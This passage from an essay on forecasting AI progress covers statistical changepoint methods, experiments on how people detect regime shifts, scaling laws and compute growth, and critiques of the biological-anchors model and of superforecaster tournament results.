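The starting odds matter as well. A forecaster who began by trusting both groups equally would favour the experts whatever the correlation.

This comparison shows which group had the better forecasts, but not whether AI progress has changed. Both groups found the results surprising. If the results were independent, someone who gave each of the four events a 50% chance would beat the experts by about 31 to 1, and someone who gave each a 90% chance would beat them by over 300 to 1. But such forecasters are easy to invent afterwards, so a fair comparison uses only forecasts that people stated in advance.

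### Updating the probability of a change

The cumulative sum test gives a yes or no, but forecasters usually want a probability. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a method that updates one with every new result. It considers every possible age of the current regime, meaning the time since the last change, and works as follows:

1. Give each possible age a probability.
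2. When a result arrives, calculate how probable it was under each age, using only the data since that regime would have begun.
3. Multiply each age's probability by this figure.
4. Divide each product in two. A share *H* goes to the possibility that a change has just happened, and the remaining 1 − *H* to the possibility that the regime continues and is one round older.
5. Rescale everything so that the probabilities add up to 1.
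6. Forecast the next result by averaging the predictions for all the ages, weighted by their probabilities.

*H* is the assumed chance of a change in any round. It equals 1/λ, where λ is the average number of rounds between changes. The forecaster chooses λ, and a smaller value makes the method more sensitive, as *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on three sets of data. For 4,050 measurements of rock from the drilling of a well, they assumed a change every 250 measurements on average. For daily movements of American share prices between 1972 and 1975, they assumed one every 250 trading days, or about once a year. For deadly explosions in coal mines between 1851 and 1962, they assumed one every 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. In the rock data, the changes the method detected corresponded well with abrupt jumps. The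 range of predictions widened after each change, because there was still little evidence about the new regime. A forecaster who decides that AI has entered a new regime should likewise become less certain at first.

The assumed frequency of changes can decide the result. To see how much it matters, take the eleven invented errors from the cumulative sum test and a simpler method, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the mathematician Albert Shiryaev. It allows for only one change, of a known size. If *O* is the odds that the change has already happened, each new result turns them into

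(*O* + *H*)/(1 − *H*) × likelihood ratio

The table shows the probability that a shift of one standard deviation has happened.

| Assumed frequency of changes | After round 5 | After round 8 | After round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 rounds | 16% | 86% | 98% |
| 1 in 50 rounds | 3% | 46% | 84% |
| 1 in 200 rounds | 1% | 17% | 55% |

After seeing the same errors over eight rounds, someone who expects frequent changes is fairly sure that one has occurred, while someone who expects changes to be rare still considers it unlikely. Both have reasoned correctly from their assumptions.

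The history of earlier AI springs should inform this assumed frequency. If none of those springs counts as a real change, then AI went 54 years without one, from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 to 2010, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/56 for the next year. Counting deep learning as one change in the 70 years since 1956 gives a similar figure, but it assumes that deep learning was a lasting change, which is what the forecaster is testing. Either way, about 1 in 50 a year seems reasonable for AI. At that rate, two or three surprising results should not convince a forecaster that a lasting change has occurred, but a decade of consistent errors would.

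Sceptics who still reject a change after many such errors must therefore be assuming that changes are extremely rare or that the errors are not independent, and it would help if they said which assumption they are making.

### How people react to possible changes

Most people judge by intuition whether something has changed, and companies have made costly mistakes both by acting on changes that never came and by dismissing real ones. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, give an example of each. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese manufacturers moving towards a new way of making chips with X-rays and shifted resources to follow them, but the industry never made the switch. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad. Its slow response ended its dominance of the American market and contributed to its bankruptcy.

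Massey and Wu ran three experiments to find out when people make each mistake. A computer drew coloured balls from a bin that held mostly red ones. Before any draw, it might switch permanently to a bin that held mostly blue ones. Participants knew the chance of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw in the first experiment. They also knew what share of the balls in each bin were its main colour, which ranged from 60% in the least informative version to 90% in the most informative. They therefore had enough information to calculate the right answer.

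In the first experiment, 40 people watched series of ten draws and estimated the probability of a switch after each ball. When switches were frequent and the bins very different, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimate by 23 percentage points, but it rose by only 12. When switches were rare and the bins similar, it should have risen by about 6 points but rose by 2. People reacted too little in 11 of the 12 versions of the experiment, and the shortfall was generally greatest when switches were frequent and the evidence was clear. Practice helped a little at the start, but the pattern lasted throughout.

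Some of this could have been an artefact of the scale, because when the right answer is close to 100%, nearly all mistakes will be too low. Massey and Wu therefore gave 32 students sequences for which the right answer was always about 40%, 50% or 60%. The students tended to overestimate the chance of a change when changes were rare and the evidence was weak, and to underestimate it when changes were frequent and the evidence was strong.

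In the last experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents per correct answer. They should have started predicting blue as soon as a switch was more likely than not. They waited on average until the true probability of a switch was 90% when switches were frequent and the bins very different, but changed their prediction at 11% when switches were rare and the bins similar. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have.

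Massey and Wu call this pattern system neglect. People respond mainly to the signal they see, and too little to how reliable such signals are and how often changes happen. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* similarly reports that participants overestimated the chance of a change when it was low and underestimated it when it was high.

System neglect could explain mistakes on both sides of the argument about AI. People will declare a new era too readily when real changes are rare and impressive demonstrations are weak evidence, as happened in earlier AI springs. If changes have become more frequent and the evidence clearer, people will adapt too slowly, which would fit the low forecasts since 2021. The experiments cannot show which situation AI is in, because Massey and Wu told their participants how often changes happened and how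 reliable the signals were. People forecasting AI have to estimate both, and should do so explicitly because intuition seems to take little account of either.

### Which results to include

All these methods can fail if forecasters choose their evidence after seeing it. Suppose 20 forecasts have no bias at all, and a writer reports only the five on which AI most exceeded expectations. Those five errors will average about 1.2 standard deviations, which looks like a larger shift than the cumulative sum test above is meant to find. Reporting only the five worst disappointments can create an equally false trend in the other direction.

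The four AI results in the tournament are open to this objection, since people discuss them partly because they were so surprising. A better test would include every AI question with a known answer. As with a reference class, the forecaster should fix the list in advance and decide then whether to leave out subjects such as hydrogen.

Some errors have little to do with how fast AI is improving. Volunteers who forecast results for the end of 2025 were 20 percentage points too low on the hacking benchmark Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen of them gave and suggested that some had relied on a feeling that the benchmark was hard instead of extending the existing trend, while others had overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to report high hacking scores. The second mistake is about what companies choose to report, so it is poor evidence of a change in the pace of research.

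Benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach 100% (saturation). Suppose past errors had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and forecasters now expect a score of 97%. Even a perfect score would be only 3 points above the forecast, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The cumulative sum test subtracts 0.5 each round, so the total would fall however good the AI was. Forecasts would appear to be accurate again even if they still underestimated AI, because the benchmark could not record a large enough error. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse by lowering the highest achievable score below 100%.

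A steady pace of improvement can also look like a sudden change. Suppose each new model's odds of answering a question correctly are four times the previous model's. A model that starts at 5% rises to 17%, a gain of 12 points. The same improvement raises a score of 20% to 50%, a gain of 30 points, but raises a score of 95% only to 99%. Forecasters who expect equal gains in percentage points will be too low in the middle of the scale and too high near the top, even though the pace of progress hasn't changed. This may explain part of the error on MATH in 2021, since the best score started at about 7% and ended near the middle of the scale, where the same improvement adds the most points.

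Measuring scores in odds instead of percentages reduces both problems. A score of 95% is odds of 19 to 1 and a score of 99% is odds of 99 to 1, so improvements near the top still show. Very high scores remain unreliable, because a few faulty questions can determine them. Forecasters eventually have to move to a harder benchmark, which brings back the selection problem, because a score that starts low has much more room to surprise people by rising than by falling.

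### Setting the alarm by its costs

No threshold is right for everyone, because the harm from false alarms and delays varies from person to person. Factories sometimes choose their settings by minimising the average long-run cost, an approach SAS calls economic design. A forecaster can do a rough version of this with the detection times above.

Suppose real changes of one standard deviation happen once every 50 years, and there is one round a year. With a threshold of *h* = 2, the forecaster can expect about 1.3 false alarms in that time and a delay of about 4.5 years before noticing the real change. If a false alarm does as much harm as one year of delay, the total harm is equivalent to about 5.7 years of delay, calculated from the unrounded figures. The table gives the totals for other thresholds, and for a false alarm that does as much harm as ten years of delay.

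| *h* | Total cost if a false alarm equals 1 year of delay | Total cost if it equals 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 10.9 |

Of these thresholds, 2 is best when false alarms have minor consequences, and 4 is best when the consequences are serious. An official who only has to commission a new study after an alarm can use 2, but a company that would have to rebuild its business needs a threshold closer to 4.

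These totals treat every year of delay as equally harmful. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* points out that long delays may deserve a higher penalty per round when an undetected change could do enormous damage. Someone preparing for dangerous AI might think the fifth year of missing a change would be far worse than the first, because systems would be more capable by then, and so would have a reason to use a lower threshold.

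A forecaster who has a probability of change, rather than an alarm, can use a simpler rule and should act once that probability exceeds *F*/(*F* + *L*), where *F* is the harm from acting when nothing has changed and *L* is the harm from failing to act when something has. If *L* is four times *F*, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. In the invented series, with changes assumed to happen once in 50 rounds, the probability passes 20% in round 8, three rounds before the cumulative sum alarm. If *F* is four times *L*, the threshold is 80%, and the forecaster waits until round 11.

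People do not seem to make this adjustment instinctively. Massey and Wu cite a 1979 experiment by Barry and Pitz in which people behaved largely the same way even when the rewards for detecting a change varied. Forecasters are more likely to consider the consequences of being wrong if they write down their threshold before the next results come in.

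## Checking whether the causes of progress have changed

Checking causes can be faster than relying on statistical alarms, which go off only after enough forecasts have been wrong. If a bus company doubles the number of buses on a route, passengers can expect shorter waits the same day, without first timing months of arrivals. But they need to know how the cause affects the outcome, since extra buses won't help if they all get stuck behind the same roadworks.

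For AI, both the growth in computation and its link to performance were public by 2020. The largest training runs began to grow faster around 2010, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of a well-known AI forecast. In 2018 OpenAI reported that their computing costs were doubling every 3.6 months. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* cites later analysis with more data that put the doubling time at about six months. In 2020 researchers published scaling laws for language models, which linked computation to performance. Anyone who combined the two findings then had grounds to suspect that the causes of progress had changed. This was a year before the first large forecasting errors on benchmarks and two years before the 2022 tournament closed.

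### Scaling laws and the growth of computation

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's error in predicting the next piece of text. The error fell along a smooth curve as they added computation, data or model size, and some of these curves held over a range of more than ten-million-fold. Using ten times as much computation cut the error by about 11%.

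Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, separated the effect of model size from the effect of data:

error = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights in the network and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 1.69 is the error that remains however large the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted error is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Multiplying both *N* and *D* by ten takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the error to 1.81, which halves the part above 1.69.

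The formula is less useful for predicting what a model will be able to do. An error of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, and at an error of 1.81 the probability is about 16%. The formula doesn't show whether a model at 16% can solve an olympiad problem. Scaling laws were good evidence that spending more would keep improving the models, but forecasters still had to guess how the improvement would affect benchmark scores.

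The range of tasks that one system could handle had changed as well. A chess program of the 1990s could only play chess, and its success meant little for translation. A language model learns to predict text, and the same model can then translate, write programs and answer law questions. One improvement in training can therefore raise scores on many tasks, including tasks the model's developers never had in mind.

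Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives most of the current growth rates in the table. The figure for the length of training runs comes from an earlier Epoch AI analysis.

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading language models | 5 times | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | Recent years |
| Performance of AI chips per dollar | 1.49 times | Since 2023 |
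| Length of training runs | 1.4 times | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times, down from about 6 times in 2023 | Since 2024 |

The figures are roughly consistent, since 3.5 times the money at 1.49 times the performance per dollar buys 5.2 times the computation. If computation grows fivefold a year, the hundredfold increase in the Chinchilla example takes just under three years. New figures are also published often. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

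### The speed-up after 2024

Epoch AI also combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times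 as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a set of machine learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these subjects, so companies can easily train models on them. Progress may not have sped up as much, or at all, on work that is harder to check.

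The faster trend has lasted. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put it at 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. The record was still the 162.5 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set in June, while the trend line had reached 165 by the end of August. The record rises in steps, and an earlier wait between records was longer, so this small shortfall is not evidence of a slowdown.

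People disagree about what caused the speed-up. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that METR's faster trend seems to start in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September, and that several non-reasoning models also fit it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives reasons to doubt that the two measures confirm each other. A point on Epoch AI's index, like a point of IQ, has no fixed size, and developers choose benchmarks with current models in mind, so a quirk of measurement could make progress appear to speed up on both.

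AI progress probably sped up because developers began to let models use more computation on each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Faster growth in training computation is a less likely cause, because that growth has held at about fivefold a year since 2020. Someone who tracked only training computation would have expected steady progress and missed the acceleration. Forecasters therefore have to track several causes of progress, the most important of which may be new.

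Forecasters can also know that a change has happened without knowing whether it will last. Todd writes that in early 2025 he could not tell whether progress would stay on the faster trend or return to the slower one. He often placed his forecasts halfway between the two, and progress turned out to be faster than he predicted. The compromise was reasonable when he had only a few months of data, and he corrected it once he had more by the end of the year.

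### What forecasters expected companies to spend

The 2022 tournament included questions about several causes of progress. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar worked out how fast participants expected spending on the largest training run to grow and compared this rate with the range Epoch AI used in a 2023 model.

| Source | Yearly growth in spending |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% |
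| Experts | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Epoch AI | 34% to 91.4% |

The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI extended recent history, while the participants' ranges come from their forecasts for 2024 and 2050, and growth could slow a great deal over those 26 years. Still, the gap is large. Over eight years, spending would multiply by 2.3 at 11% annual growth, by 10 at 34%, and by 180 at 91.4%.

Even Epoch AI's range was low. The research behind it had found that training costs roughly tripled each year between 2009 and 2022, and the current figure is 3.5 times a year, or 250% growth.

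Superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had spent about $50 million on training GPT-4 by August 2022, so the forecast was probably already too low when the superforecasters made it. They couldn't have looked up GPT-4's cost, because OpenAI had not yet announced the model.

Some teams did examine spending and concluded that it had stalled. One wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another calculated that if OpenAI's 2018 trend had continued, a training run in 2021 would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. It added that the trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies' entire budgets. The team was right that costs could not keep doubling every 3.6 months, but that doesn't justify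 the 8.4-year doubling time implied by the median superforecaster's answers.

Other teams argued that technology companies were cutting costs, and that developers were running out of training text and would build smaller models because of Hoffmann's results. A few participants made the simpler mistake of using old hardware prices, so they predicted that computation would cost more in the future than it already did.

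These forecasters looked at the right cause but gave too much weight to a few flat years. The cost of the largest training run rises in jumps, when a company decides to build something bigger, so a short pause is weak evidence about the long-run growth rate.

Hadshar also put the participants' forecasts into Epoch AI's model, which estimates when AI will make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' inputs, and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Spending growth made the most difference, followed closely by algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers get the same result with less computation.

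But low expectations about spending explain only part of the superforecasters' doubts. Even with their inputs, the model produced a 53% chance of such growth by 2070, while they put the chance at about 4%. Most of them must also have doubted that enough computation would produce AI of this kind, and better spending figures would not have resolved that doubt.

### The biological-anchors model

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known forecast from causes in 2020. Instead of asking how earlier predictions had fared, she estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train an AI that could transform the economy:

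1. Estimate how much computation this would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, or all the brains in evolutionary history.
2. Forecast how much computation developers will be able to buy, from their budgets and the price of chips.
3. Adjust for algorithmic progress. The result is called effective computation.
4. Find the year when the amount available reaches the amount required.

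Cotra's median date was around 2050. Nobody can check that date yet, but her assumptions about growth have proved much too low. Astral Codex Ten compares them with Epoch AI's measurements, using a 2025 analysis by John Crox. Her figures implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. *Takeoff speeds update* finds an even larger gap for Davidson's related model, where expected growth was about 2.5-fold and measured growth was about 12-fold.

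According to Astral Codex Ten, the distance from GPT-3 to the required computation was about twelve factors of ten. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, covering it takes 12/log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes less than 12 years. (Cotra's date was later than 2042 because she expected growth in spending to slow down.)

The gap was mainly due to algorithmic progress, which Cotra assumed would be about 30% a year but was measured at about 200%. Using the measured rate raises her projected yearly growth from 3.6-fold to 3.6 × 3/1.3, or about 8.3-fold. Much of the remaining gap comes from longer training runs, which she left out. Her forecasts for budgets and chip prices were close, while the tournament's participants later did badly on both.

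Her estimate rested mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving time of two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative AI that nobody has built.

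Later research found that progress can look ten times slower on an easy task than on a hard one, because researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains on the easy task. By 2019, matching AlexNet's performance was easy. Cotra's adjustment added to the error, but most of it came from measuring progress on an easy task. Even with the study's own rate, effective computation would have grown only about 4.7-fold a year.

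Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this and complained that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research argued that Cotra should have entered ranges for such inputs instead of single numbers. Her model gave only about an 8% chance that enough computation would be available by 2030. A range that included much faster algorithmic progress would have raised the probability of early dates.

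A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that Cotra may have felt pressure to reach a respectable date, and so would have offset a higher figure for algorithmic progress by adjusting something else. The reply was that only one suitable study existed in 2020, which left her little freedom on the number that mattered most. The commenter answered that she had other ways to get an earlier date, because when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a higher figure for algorithmic progress. This suspicion is hard to test, and it applies equally to sceptics, who also have reputations to protect.

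Forecasts based on inputs can also be too early. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI for 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. But others can find and replace the faulty part of this kind of forecast. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date moved to 2030. That date may also be wrong if the estimate of the required computation is too low.

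### Expert systems and driverless cars

Growth in spending is not enough to identify a lasting change. The expert-systems boom collapsed soon after a period of rapid growth, in which, according to a history Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry went from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. If that means from $5 million to $2 billion, the industry more than doubled each year on average, which is faster than the top of Epoch AI's range for training costs.

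Three questions might have helped a forecaster at the time:

- Do results improve with an input that money can buy?
- Do improvements appear on tasks that nobody chose in advance?
- Do they arrive when the method predicts?

Expert systems depended partly on computing power, which money could buy. In 1984, Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, argued that these systems used programming techniques about 20 years old, which had become practical because computing power was cheaper. But a faster computer did not give a system any more knowledge. People had to interview specialists and write more rules, and had to start again for each new job. The systems were still useful. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 more in development, and saved about $10 million a year, or roughly $100,000 per working system.

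The method also gave people no way to predict when anything would happen. Enthusiasts described systems that would pool the knowledge of many medical specialists and outperform any doctor, but they had no measured trend pointing to that result. A careful observer in 1984, when the industry was still booming, could therefore have answered only partly yes to the first question and no to the second and third.

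Driverless cars are a harder case because they eventually worked. Around 2016, several companies promised them for about 2020 or 2021. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but most others missed their dates. By spring 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities.

Companies could buy sensors, computers and test miles, and their self-driving cars improved. But the remaining mistakes happened in rare situations, so companies learned less from each additional mile. Proving that the cars were safe was also slow. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would have a 5% chance (e^−3) of covering 300 million miles without a death, so a company would need about that many miles with no deaths to show convincingly that its cars were safer.

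A self-driving car's skill in Phoenix didn't automatically carry over to a snowy city, let alone to other kinds of work. The promised dates came from business plans, not from a measured trend that showed when the cars would be good enough.

| | Expert systems, 1980s | Driverless cars, about 2016 | Language models, since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results improve with an input that money can buy | Partly | Partly, with shrinking gains | Yes |
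| Improvements on tasks not chosen in advance | No | No | Yes |
| Improvements arrive when the method predicts | No | No | Yes for error in predicting text, but not for benchmark scores |

The questions correctly separate language models from both earlier booms, but this is weak support for the questions, because anyone choosing them today already knows how those booms went. A negative answer also doesn't mean that a technology will never arrive. It was a good reason to distrust the 2020 date for driverless cars, but the cars did eventually arrive.

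### When growth will slow

Sceptics reply that every growth curve flattens, and that nobody can see the turning point beforehand. The mathematics supports them. Suppose two quantities follow S-shaped curves, in which growth slows as the quantity approaches a limit. Both start at 1 and at first double every year, but the limit is 1,000 for the first and a million for the second. After five years the first is 31.0 and the second is 32.0, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. After ten years they are 506 and 1,023, and the first has begun to flatten. A good fit to past data therefore can't show how much growth is left.

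Evidence about causes can help because forecasters can estimate the limits of some inputs. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects the leading companies to reach that length around 2027. Growth in computation will then slow unless the companies compensate by using more chips at once.

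The supply of chips is another limit. The computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, but the total computing power of new chips grows only 2.5-fold, so the share of new chips that the largest run needs doubles every year. If that share were 2% today (an invented figure), it would reach 100% in less than six years. One of the two trends has to change before then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* makes a similar point about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been expanding faster than the world's supply of computing power and can't do so for long once they use a large share of it. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so the world can't easily speed up construction to match.

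Progress could continue even if training computation grew more slowly. If its growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase would take five years instead of three. Better methods could make up some of the difference, as they may have done in 2024.

Investors could also lose confidence, as they did in the 1980s. One participant in an Astral Codex Ten discussion argued that a rich company such as Google would then buy its rivals' data centres cheaply and continue, delaying progress by a year or two. A commenter objected that companies would probably stop investing in chip factories, so the amount of computing power added worldwide each year would stay about the same instead of growing. If so, a delay of only a year or two seems optimistic, because buying existing data centres creates no new computing power.

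Another participant in the discussion wrote that although all trends end, predictions that a trend will stop have a worse record than predictions that it will continue. The research on technology costs supports this, since extending a trend worked reasonably well, with errors that grew over time. Growth will eventually flatten, which is a reason to widen the range of predicted dates, especially on the late side, but not to assume that it will flatten soon. A sceptic who expects it to flatten soon can make the claim testable by naming the input that will run out, and when.

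## Forecasting before the question is settled

A forecaster has to give probabilities now, without knowing whether growth will flatten. Research on superforecasters is a natural starting point because it has measured which habits go with accuracy. But most of the events it covers ended with no change, so its advice needs some adjustment for a field that may be going through a regime change.

### What the tournaments measured

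Between 2011 and 2015, American intelligence agencies sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments with at least 100 questions a year, on subjects such as missile tests and the Greek debt crisis. The winning team, a research group called the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments on its volunteers. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that a training course lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. The team chose at random who took the course, so the training probably caused the gain.

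The course taught several things at once, including how to find reference classes, average different sources and avoid common biases. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used for each forecast. Using reference classes was the only principle associated with significantly better scores. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because forecasters chose when to use each principle and may have looked for base rates mainly where good ones existed.

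Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how 515 forecasters in the same tournaments revised their probabilities on 481 questions. The typical question stayed open for about three months. People who revised often and in small steps scored about half a standard deviation better than average, and people who made rare, large revisions scored about half a standard deviation worse. Their Brier scores were about 0.15 and 0.22 respectively, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0.25. Superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and moved 11 percentage points at a time, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points for the main sample.

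Small revisions were mostly a sign that the first forecast had been good, so they don't show that careful people should revise slowly. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with each revision 30% smaller, scores worsened by up to 4%. Making each revision 20 to 30% larger improved scores by 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have gained from larger revisions.

A different check gave the opposite result. If a forecaster revises only for good reasons, the squared changes on a question should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first probability. This is 0.16 for a first forecast of 20%. Most people's forecasts moved more than this, especially if they made large revisions. Both results can be true if people reacted too little to real news but also changed their numbers for no good reason.

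The link between small updates and accuracy also varied with the kind of question. For 73% of the questions, the event asked about did not happen by the deadline. On those, forecasters who updated in small steps tended to score significantly better. On the rest, the relationship was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance, although only 165 people had answered enough of them to be included. The difference makes sense because each week that passes without the event justifies a slightly lower probability. Atanasov and colleagues doubt that calm conditions explain their results, since the questions covered the Arab Spring, but they accept that the findings may not apply where large shifts are far more common.

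### Long-range forecasts of things that rarely change

Forecasts of human-level AI look much further ahead than three months. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Participants in both years predicted which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, and those in 1997 also predicted which borders would change.

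Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the weapons questions, and other participants scored 0.057, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The specialists also beat the base rate by 0.22 standard deviations, even though Tetlock and colleagues had calculated that rate with hindsight. On the border questions, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so the specialists had no advantage, although both groups beat the base rate. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

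These results show that some people can forecast 25 years ahead, at least on subjects the researchers chose because they change slowly. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, notes that most of the questions may have been easier than questions about faster-moving subjects.

The proliferation specialists also came closest to the correct formula for cumulative risk. If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within 25 years is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. But the formula assumes a constant yearly risk. If the risk rose to 10% after five years, the true figure would be 89%, and the 40% estimate would be far too low.

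In 1997, specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and non-specialists gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists had the better average score over the 10- and 25-year questions, 0.01 against 0.06. If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that top forecasters may have adapted to steady conditions and may be more vulnerable when base rates become volatile, but their data include no volatile period on which to test this.

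They recommend a different scoring rule, the logarithmic score, when a missed event would be a disaster. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If an event occurs, the penalty is 2.3 for a forecast of 10% and 4.6 for a forecast of 1%, twice as much. The Brier scores would be 0.81 and 0.98, which hardly separates the two forecasters.

### Why small steps fall behind

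Suppose a forecaster predicts the best score on a test each year and moves the forecast a fifth of the way towards each new result. If the true level is constant and results scatter around it by about 6 points, the forecast will usually be within about 2 points of the true level. A forecaster who moves halfway each time will typically be off by about 3.5 points. Smaller steps are more accurate when the process is stable because they average out more of the noise.

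If the level suddenly rises by 30 points, the cautious forecaster closes only about half of the gap in three years, while the excitable one closes seven eighths of it. If scores instead begin to rise by 5 points every year, the cautious forecaster's error grows until the yearly correction, a fifth of the error, equals 5 points. The forecasts then stay 25 points too low, even though the forecaster raises them every year.

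Repeatedly revising a forecast in the same direction can be reasonable. The estimated probability that an event will happen by a deadline should usually fall gradually while the event hasn't happened, and jump if it does. But if a forecast of a score or a price has to be raised year after year, the earlier forecasts were too low.

Small adjustments to a forecast are right when each piece of news is weak evidence, as most political news is. But a forecaster who makes small adjustments out of habit will adjust too little when the evidence is strong.

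### Keeping two models

A forecaster who is unsure whether the process has changed can keep a model for each possibility and weight the two. Say that a milestone has a 5% chance under the old regime and a 60% chance under the new one. With 80% of the weight on the old regime, the forecast is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%

New evidence changes the weights. The odds for the new regime start at 1 to 4. Evidence that is three times as probable under the new regime as under the old one raises them to 3 to 4, which gives the new regime a weight of 3/7, or about 43%.

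| Evidence for the new regime | Weight on the new regime | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 16% |
| 3 to 1 | 43% | 29% |
| 9 to 1 | 69% | 43% |
| 65 to 1 | 94% | 57% |

The four AI results in the 2022 tournament favoured the domain experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by 65 to 1 if they were independent, and by a little under 3 to 1 if they amounted to a single observation. If the two groups' forecasts stood for the two regimes, the forecaster's view of that one question would decide between about 29% and 57%. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.3 to 1 and a forecast of 36%. (The domain experts are a poor stand-in for a new regime, because the results surprised them too.)

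The milestone may be years away, so the forecaster also needs nearer events to which the models assign different probabilities. Suppose next year's score on some benchmark has a 10% chance of passing 60% under the old regime and a 50% chance under the new one. If the score passes 60%, the likelihood ratio is 5 in favour of the new regime, and the milestone forecast rises from 16% to 36%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 90/50, or 1.8, in favour of the old regime, and the forecast falls to 12%.

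With these weights, the score has an 18% chance of passing. The average of the two possible forecasts is therefore 0.18 × 36% + 0.82 × 12%, which is 16% again. This checks that the forecasts are consistent, because anyone who expects, on average, to raise a forecast after the next result should raise it now.

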